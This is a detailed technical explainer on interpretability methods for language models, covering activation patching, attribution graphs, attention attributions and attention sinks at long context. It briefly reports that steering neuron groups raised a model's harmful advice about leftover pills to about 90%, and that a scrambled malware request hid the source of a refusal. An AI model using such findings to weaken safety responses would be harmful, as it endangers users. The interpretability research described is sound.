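Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one place and lead to different answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which a model should continue with "are" and "is". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the hidden states. They then run the second prompt again, but replace the state at one position and layer with the saved state from the first. The layers above continue from the new state. If the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer, the replacement caused the change, because nothing else was different.

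The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. A change that raises or lowers both logits by the same amount does not affect this difference.

The numbers in this example are invented. A 30-layer model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". With "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", it answers "Sacramento". Each city name is a single token, so token positions match across the two prompts. The logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento" is 16 − 10 = 6 in the Dallas run and 9 − 13 = −4 in the Oakland run, a gap of 10. The table shows the results of patching states from the Dallas run into the Oakland run.

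| Patched state (invented data) | Austin | Sacramento | Difference | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 13 | −4 | 0% |
| City, after layer 5 | 15.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 95% |
| City, after layer 15 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 50% |
| City, after layer 25 | 9 | 13 | −4 | 0% |
| "is", after layer 5 | 9 | 13 | −4 | 0% |
| "is", after layer 15 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 60% |
| "is", after layer 25 | 16 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 95% |

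Nearly the whole effect depends on the state at the city after layer 5, and on the state at "is" after layer 25. Attention heads in the layers between must have moved the information, since only attention moves information between positions. The two shares for layer 15 add up to 110%, which is possible because later layers don't simply add the states together.

Some results are known in advance, so they are useful as checks. Patching the city's starting state must restore exactly 100%, because the prompts differ only there. Patching the last position after the last layer must also restore exactly 100%, because the model computes the logits from that state alone.

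Patching measures only the effects of what differs between two prompts. In this example, it doesn't measure the effect of the words "capital" and "state", although the answer depends on them, because both prompts contain them. In a long document, a researcher could replace one paragraph with another of equal length and patch the model's internal states for the whole paragraph. The result would depend partly on the replacement, so the experiment would need controls for that choice.

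Ablation replaces part of a state with zeros or with its average over many texts, so it doesn't require a second prompt. Arora and colleagues mainly use averages, because zeros can produce a state unlike any the model normally computes.

### Attention masking

Attention masking blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen earlier tokens, whereas patching changes the activations at a position. The researcher sets the attention scores for those position-token pairs to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero.

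Suppose a report contains a crucial paragraph and ends with a question. In a model with full attention, blocking all later positions from attending to the paragraph in every layer has the same effect as deleting it, except that the other tokens stay the same distance apart. Blocking this attention only from layer 21 upwards tests whether earlier layers have already moved the information. If the model still gives the same answer, layers 1 to 20 had copied enough of the information to later positions. If only the last position is blocked, information from the paragraph can still reach it through the positions in between. In the toy model, half of the effect remained after this block.

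Masking one passage raises the weights on the others, because the weights must still sum to one. If a head gives three passages weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. A changed answer may then come from the missing passage or from the extra weight on the other two. The researcher can instead set the first weight to zero after the softmax, but then the weights sum to only 0.5, which never happens in a normal run. Linear-attention layers have no softmax weights to mask.

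Masking tests whether part of the prompt has an effect, which attention weights alone can't do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which Jain and Wallace found only a low correlation between attention weights and the importance of the inputs.

### Gradients instead of thousands of runs

A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers has 60,000 states to patch, each of which takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives of the logit difference $m$ with respect to every state. Multiplying them by the differences between the two prompts' states gives the estimate:

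$$m_{\text{patched}} - m \approx (v_{\text{new}} - v)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is the original state and $v_{\text{new}}$ is the state that would replace it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main computation is two forward passes and one backward pass per observation.

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly between the two states, and attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, and the first token's score is 5 points higher, which gives it 99.3% of the weight. Small changes to that score hardly affect the weight. An estimate based on the derivative would therefore put the first token's weight at 92.7% after its score is lowered by 10 points, when the true figure is 0.7%.

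Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the derivative over several points between the two states. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for this, then compared the result with RelP, a method that needs only one. RelP treats attention weights and other nonlinear factors as constants during the backward pass. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, and 40 other pairs to evaluate them. For a set of neurons $C$, they measured

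$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the logit difference with all other neurons at their average values, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every neuron at its average. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave a score close to 1, and setting those neurons to their averages removed nearly the whole effect. This is strong evidence for the selected neurons, because the test ran on the original model. But it covers short sentences and a single grammatical choice, and the attention heads kept working outside the test.

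CircuitLasso, a method from Yin and colleagues, records the activity of components over many texts and fits a regression that predicts later components from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. It needs no backward pass. On 17 test tasks, mostly for small artificial models whose true circuits are known, it averaged 3.16 errors per circuit and took 16 seconds per task, compared with 2.98 errors and 49 seconds for attribution patching with integrated gradients.

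Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing links, but the links it does find are correlations between components. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues attribute this link to training sentences where the two occur together. Their ablation tests support the circuits as a whole, but not each individual link. CircuitLasso also normally gives one circuit for a whole set of texts, so it's better suited to finding candidates than to explaining what one passage did.

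### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) introduced a method for mapping the influences behind one answer without first guessing the mechanism. Its examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers.

They start by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a state, but a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

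$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, z_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. Training fits the matrices $E$ and $D$. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

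The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The smaller model's replacement matched its top prediction in half of cases, on prompts that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error term and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

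With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output token. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between them, including paths through attention heads. To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the inputs of each node to sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

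$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum covers all the paths without listing them. Because it uses absolute values, it counts an influence against the answer the same as one in favour. The team uses these scores to prune the graph, which typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

In one example, the smaller model completes the invented acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the answer traces back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right letter in the right place. To test this, the team reversed the sign of selected features in the original model, with attention weights still fixed. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened later features that promote "DA".

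The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out because it holds the attention weights fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that direct effects calculated this way are exact for the fixed model but omit how features influence the attention pattern. That influence may be the important part of how an instruction such as "use only the second document" works.

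### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues added the missing part in July 2025. Their method relies on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear: doubling either the state at the query position or the state at the key position doubles the score. In a simple attention layer, the score for position $t$ reading position $s$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(t,s) = x(t)^{\top}\, W\, x(s)$$

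where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, including the constant factor. A sparse autoencoder describes each state as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\mathrm{score}(t,s) = \sum_i\sum_j a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\; f_i^{\top} W f_j + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at position $t$, and $f_i$ is its direction. Each term, called a query-key attribution, is the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions, so the researcher sorts them by size and looks at the largest. With rotary encoding, $W$ also depends on the distance between the positions.

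The researcher also needs to know which heads matter for the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore divide each edge between neighbouring layers into a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. They then divide the attention part among the heads. A head's share, or head loading, is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\; w_h(p_t,p_s)$$

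The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ turn the source feature's direction $v_s$ into what head $h$ would write at the target's position $p_t$. The product with $v_t$ measures how much of that output matches the target feature. The last factor is the head's attention weight from $p_t$ to the source's position $p_s$. The head loadings identify the heads that carried the information, and the query-key attributions explain those heads' attention scores.

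### "Aunt Sally" and induction heads

In one prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first sentence mentions visits to "Aunt Sally", and the second breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". In the original attribution graph, a strong edge runs from the token "Sally" in the prompt to the answer "Sally". The edge shows which token the answer came from, but not why the attention heads selected that token from the whole text.

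The new method reveals two stages. At the first "Sally", features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Heads that make this match copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", so the state at "Sally" includes features for a name that follows "Aunt". Researchers call these previous-token heads.

Later, at the second "Aunt", another set of heads gives high attention scores to names, especially names of aunts or uncles. "Sally" scores highly because of the features copied to it in the first stage. The heads then move the "Sally" information to the last position, where it activates features that promote "Sally" as the next word.

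The heads in the second stage are induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely after another A. This requires at least two layers, because an induction head can only match a key that an earlier layer has already marked with the preceding token. The mechanism works for names or codes that were absent from the training data, because the pairing comes from the context.

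To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They lowered the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their keys. The values stayed the same, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. When the researchers lowered the features far enough, the model stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts instead. This shows that the features guide attention on this prompt, which neither a probe nor the attention weights could have shown.

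Several matches can also contribute at once. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the heads match "Mary" with the token that followed it earlier. They separately match two features for names of aunts. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position, which would matter if a text named several aunts.

Heads can also respond to whether two things fit together. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two agree, and others do so when they clash. When the team replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the heads changed where they attended and the answer flipped to "No", although the prompt still contained "yellow".

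### When other heads compensate

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads to remove the copying. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so, which researchers call the hydra effect. When they froze the attention weights of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. They mention this result only briefly, but it fits their explanation, since heads with frozen attention weights can't compensate.

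Seeing no change after disabling one head is weak evidence that the head did nothing, because another part of the model may have the same effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest case as an OR gate, in which two paths carry the same information and either is enough. The answer is lost only if both are disabled. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient circuit will keep one path and drop the other. Testing combinations of heads could reveal both paths, but 20 heads have more than a million combinations.

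When the other heads are frozen, the experiment measures how much the chosen heads contributed in the original run. A researcher who wants to remove an effect from a model needs to know what the model would do without those heads, which requires letting the other heads respond to the change.

A single attention head may also be too small a unit to test. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse features to imitate an attention layer. When they tied each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found signs that some attention features spread across layers. These are preliminary results from one 18-layer model, but they suggest researchers should test groups of heads.

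### What reconstruction errors hide

An error node has no incoming edges, so every path traced back to one stops there. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku, the errors amount to about 22% on a normalised scale. They sometimes hide the whole explanation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

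Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids these gaps. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that never passes through an error node. The completeness score is the share of inputs to important nodes that come from features or tokens, so a node with some error inputs still counts in part. In one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly two fifths of the influence passed through at least one error node.

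Newer designs have brought small improvements. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer within a total of 360 per token. This raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04 and the average completeness score by 0.008, compared with a fixed number per layer.

A higher replacement score doesn't guarantee that the replacement model behaves more like the original. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an overview of work by several laboratories, gives an example from GPT-2. Extra training cut the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Similarly, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as small sets of the model's own neurons did,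 but altered the model's predictions substantially more.

The most direct test of a graph is to change a feature in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the actual effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual shifts in the model's whole state had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over further layers, especially in the predicted size of a shift, so a graph is better evidence for a short step than for a chain through the whole model.

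### Competition between positions

A query-key attribution explains a token's attention score, but after the softmax, the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If a pair of features adds 3 to every token's score, none of the weights change. A token can also gain weight because other tokens' scores fall. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions at every position, but they have to look for important competing tokens by hand.

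ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), includes all competing tokens when it estimates what caused a head's attention weight. It splits the head's matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and splits each state into the outputs of earlier components. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate changes the final attention weight, then removes the strongest until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed candidates as the cause and repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

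The method needs only one forward pass through the original model, without a replacement model or a second prompt. Franco and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end in "Mary". For Gemma-2 2B, its graphs had 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

ACC++ selects signals whose removal stops the head from attending to the token, so this effect alone doesn't show that the signals matter for the answer. In separate tests, removing subsets of them often affected the model's performance on the task while barely changing the states. Automatic descriptions of the signals passed a statistical test in 63% of cases for GPT-2 small but only 31% for Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also can't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which leaves gaps in its paths.

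Other groups make attention easier to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models to use fewer attention links. In an example where the model turns "large" into "small", five query-key pairs carried 80% of the attribution between the two concepts, while the ordinary model had a much more complicated circuit. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which sparse units replace both the attention heads and the MLPs. For each attention unit, it lists the pairs of features that made the unit attend where it did.

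### One prompt at a time

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, which records a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The prompt's wording can also change the mechanism. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used different circuits for the sentences about Mary and John depending on which name came first. When the right answer was the second name in the opening pair, several heads marked it as the second item, and a later head used that mark to find the answer. When the right answer came first, that later head relied on more general cues. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits depended more on surface wording.

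A graph for one prompt is evidence only about that prompt, so researchers have to repeat the analysis on variants before they can generalise. This used to be slow because they had to group and label hundreds of features by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling. It estimates how much each prompt token contributed to each neuron's activity and how much that neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model describes the groups.

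Arora and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well another model could predict the neurons' profiles from them. On groups chosen by people, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. Interventions also supported many of the labels. When asked about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

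ADAG can also trace a harmful answer back to particular words. In one prompt, a user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking all of them. It gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 sampled answers. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, while doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Switching off the "pills" group also increased the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so it disrupted more than the safety response. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, harmful answers were less common when attribution to the "pills" group was stronger and more common when attribution to the "ridiculous" group was stronger.

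Even a much simpler pipeline can label useful parts of a graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model short descriptions of a graph's features and ask it to group them. They tested this on 100 questions in which Gemma-2-2B has to identify a state or country before it can name the capital. The pipeline found a group for this intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing the group generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying it raised the probability. Labeling a graph this way costs between 3 and 61 cents, while a researcher would need one or two hours to do it by hand. However, the pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position, so the researcher still has to go back to the graph to find which part of the prompt a group came from.

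## What happens to attention as the prompt grows?

Attention weights must sum to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others. The loss can be negligible or large, depending on the added token's attention score.

### How one token's share shrinks

Suppose that only one of a prompt's $n$ tokens matters for the answer. A head scores it $g$ points above the other $n-1$ tokens, which all score the same. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the other scores to 0. The relevant token's attention share is then

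$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

For $g=5$, $e^g$ is about 148. The share is 148/(148 + 999), or 0.13, at 1,000 tokens and 148/(148 + 99,999), or 0.0015, at 100,000. To keep a share of one half, $e^g$ must equal $n-1$, so the lead has to be

$$g=\ln(n-1)$$

Each tenfold increase in length therefore requires another 2.3 points. A trained model can't raise its scores without limit, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when scores are bounded, the largest attention weight approaches zero as the text grows. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues call this softmax crowding in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and give it as one reason usable context grows more slowly than nominal context.

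Now suppose that one of the other tokens is a rival with the same score $g$. The share becomes

$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{2e^{g}+n-2}$$

A rival token with the same attention score as the relevant token gets the same weight at any prompt length, so the head copies equally from both. If the relevant token had nearly all the weight before, its share falls by about half when the rival is added. Widening the score gap over the background tokens doesn't favor the relevant token, because it raises both weights equally. With $k$ such rivals, the relevant token's share can't exceed $1/(k+1)$.

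| Tokens | Share with a lead of 5 | Share with a lead of 10 | Lead of 10, one rival | Lead needed for one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 13.8 |

In the bottom rows, the rival hardly changes the share because ordinary tokens already hold most of the weight. Dilution by many irrelevant tokens and competition from a few similar ones are therefore separate problems. In real prompts scores vary, and the exponential gives the highest ones disproportionate weight. A token that scores 5 points above the background gets as much weight as about 148 background tokens combined.

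### Why heads park weight on the first token

Often the text contains nothing that an attention head matches, as when a head that matches the names of aunts processes a text without any. Softmax must still assign the head's attention weight to some earlier token, as Kim, Shin and Park (2026) explain in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. Most models learn to put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a 15-billion-parameter model that gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer.

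The value a head reads from a sink tends to be small, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds little to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore suggests searching for sinks by their high attention weight and small value.

The first token is a natural attention sink because every later position can read it, as Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOCUSFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and examined one 4,096-token example with several turns and tool calls. Five sink tokens received 30.1% of the attention, while the prompts and tool outputs together received 13.5%. Their training method lets context tokens attend in both directions, which removes the first token's special status. It improved accuracy on a long-context reasoning test by about 10 to 14 points over standard fine-tuning. But the method also adds temporary weights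 during training, so the gain doesn't show that the sink had hurt accuracy.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that the training objective is one cause of heavy attention to the first token. They compared models of about a million parameters that differed only in this objective. Models trained to predict the next token at every position put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, while models trained only to answer a final question put 4.9% there. The two groups answered about equally well. However, the 31.6% is an average of three runs with very different results: 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

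Attention sinks probably have no single mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a constant term in the queries, the first MLP's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models lack one or another of these components and still have sinks.

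A sink is less of an obstacle to the relevant token than the raw percentages suggest. If the sink takes half the weight when nothing relevant is present, it counts as much as all the other tokens together, which has the same effect as doubling the length of the prompt. To make up for this, the relevant token's score must be $\ln 2$, or 0.7 points, higher.

Sink percentages are also hard to compare across prompt lengths. When Rizwan and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 96 to 768 tokens, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but it rose from about 30 times to 97 times what the token would get if attention were split evenly.

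### Do recent designs remove the sink?

Developers have tried two main changes. The first is a gate that can shrink a head's output after attention:

$$\tilde o(t)=o(t)\odot\sigma\big(W_g\,h(t)\big)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the state at the current position, $W_g$ is a trained matrix, and $\sigma$ turns each number into one between 0 and 1. The operation $\odot$ multiplies each number in the output by its own gate value. A head with nothing to contribute can have gate values near 0, so it no longer needs a sink.

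In Qiu and colleagues' model, adding the gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Other versions of the gate lowered it less, to 30.1% when all heads used the same gate values, 29.7% when the gate acted on the value vectors before attention, and 36.4% when the gate values were the same for every input. Alibaba has since adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next, and the full-attention layers of Kimi K3 use it too.

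The second change adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$w(t,s)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{score}(t,s)}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{\mathrm{score}(t,r)}+e^{b}}$$

The trained number $b$ works as the score of an imaginary token with no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses this design, and DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink.

The evidence on both changes is mixed. In the 124-million-parameter models of *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the learned constant cut the weight on the first position to 0.5%, but the models with only a gate kept their sink there. Rizwan and colleagues found that a gate lowered the share from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. Their gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the much larger model from Qiu and colleagues. Small scale or short training may explain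 why the gates failed in both studies. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that DeepSeek-V4's learned sink doesn't absorb all the spare attention, and that the first token can still receive a substantial share.

Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores for the million-token window but no measurements of where the attention goes, so we don't know whether the model's attention sink has disappeared at that length.

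Removing the sink seems to help mainly beyond the lengths used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained two models on 32,000-token texts, one with the gate and one without. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests, and the other scored 79.5. The researchers then rescaled the rotary angles to extend both models to 128,000 tokens without further training. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the other 31.7. The researchers suggest that the ordinary model relied on its sink to regulate attention, and that the sink couldn't adapt to the new angles. But the gate also makes each head's computation more flexible, which may account for part of the gain.

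Kim and colleagues found that gating also changes the geometry of a layer's output. Many positions read the same value from the sink, so their states share a component. In a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gate reduced patterns closely aligned with the sink to 74% of their strength on a standardised measure, and other patterns to 94.5%.

### Sharpening attention with length

Since the lead needed for a fixed share grows with $\ln n$, one remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. If the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is $\ln 100{,}000/\ln 1{,}000$, or 1.67, at 100,000. A lead of 5 points then becomes 8.3, which raises the share at 100,000 tokens from 0.0015 to 0.04. A lead of 6.9 points before scaling, which gives a share of one half at 1,000 tokens, gives the same share at any length.

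Sharpening does nothing for a relevant token that is tied with a rival. If the rival scores slightly higher, sharpening increases its advantage.

Hu and colleagues tested a mild version on one of their small full-attention models, trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. They had removed the slowest-rotating pairs from its rotary encoding, so longer texts produced no unfamiliar angles. At 8,000 tokens, the model's attention was about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 85 tokens. That number rose to nearly 1,200 at 64,000 tokens.

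Without retraining the model, the researchers multiplied each query beyond position 8,192 by a factor that reached 1.14 at 32,000 tokens and 1.28 at 128,000. This roughly halved the loss in attention's concentration. At 128,000 tokens, the model's accuracy rose from 0% to 98% at finding one planted item, and from 0% to 48% when the text contained several similar items. Because the scaling changed only the sharpness of attention, these gains are good evidence that dilution caused much of the failure. The scaling hardly helped the model follow a chain of variable assignments, where accuracy stayed at 21% or lower beyond the training length.

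### Does length itself do harm?

Models often become less accurate on long inputs, a problem known as context rot. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) credits the term to a 2025 report by the company Chroma on 18 leading models. Researchers disagree about whether the decline is caused by the number of tokens or by their content.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length itself lowers accuracy. They took short problems in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge and inserted filler between the information and the question. To check that the model could still find the information, they asked it in separate runs to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, without error, but its accuracy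 on these problems fell by 24.2%.

They then made the filler less distracting. Replacing the essays with spaces still left losses of at least 7% for Llama and Mistral-7B, and moving the information right next to the question still left losses of up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler so the models could attend only to the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

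Dilution can't explain the losses under masking, because masked tokens drop out of the softmax sum. Only the distance between the information and the question changed. The experiment therefore shows that a long gap can cause losses, but not that a long text does. Liu argues that models never encounter such gaps in training and that the masked results should be compared with results from the same filler left visible.

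In Liu's test, a context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. The rest is either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements that give codes for 51 different nouns. Liu keeps the context length and the position of the relevant statement fixed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on this test and on a smaller MMLU test.

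| Added text | Code found, 32,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1% |
| Neutral, visible | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Neutral, masked | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | – | 36.0% |
| Competing statements | 11–21% (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | – |

Neutral text did almost no harm when visible and more when masked, so masking is a poor test of length, at least for retrieval. The table also weakens the evidence from spaces, since thousands of them in a row do far more damage than ordinary filler of the same length. Even so, spaces add length without adding competing statements, so content in Liu's sense can't be the whole explanation.

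Nearly all the loss from competing statements came from those that gave the river a different code. Extra statements about other nouns hardly mattered, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss. Liu measures this loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability falls. At 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 without a conflicting code, 1.37 with one and 2.24 with two.

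But nothing in the prompt marks one code as the right one. Even a perfect reader could only guess between the river's two codes, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With two conflicts, guessing gives a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The ambiguity of the question therefore accounts for about half of the measured losses in these cases. At 32,000 tokens, a context contained about 50 conflicting codes on average. Guessing among them would give a loss of about 3.9, and the median measured loss was 4.76.

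### How well attention on the evidence predicts the loss

Liu also measured how much attention still went to the evidence as the context grew. For each model, he chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short context, then recorded the average share of attention they gave it from the last token of the question. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

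The threshold is consistent with the arithmetic. If it also holds at 32,000 tokens, neutral filler can be harmless at that length only if the evidence scores about 9.8 points higher than the average filler token. That lead would not protect against a second code for the river, which can score as high as the first.

These results call for caution, partly because most of the trials covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, and length can't explain much variance when it varies so little. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention share explained about a third of the variance in the two models tested and length explained 2% to 3%, but length again varied only fourfold. In contexts without conflicting codes, attention share explained just 2% to 10%. It thus mostly tracks the effect of the conflicts and does much less to explain why a model fails without them.

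Liu didn't change the attention share, so the study can't show that low attention caused the errors. Its main results come from one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. One of these models, OLMo-2-1B, did lose some accuracy with neutral filler, falling to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

On the evidence so far, content matters far more than length when a model only has to look up a fact. For reasoning, the question is still open. Liu reproduced the masking losses on MMLU, where 30,000 masked tokens lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points, but tested visible neutral text only up to about 4,000 tokens. Du and colleagues found that shortening the context helps. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral solved 35.5% of arithmetic problems, but 66.7% when it first recited the relevant part and answered from that alone. Reciting removes both the extra length and the distracting essays,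 so this result doesn't show how much each one lowered accuracy.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

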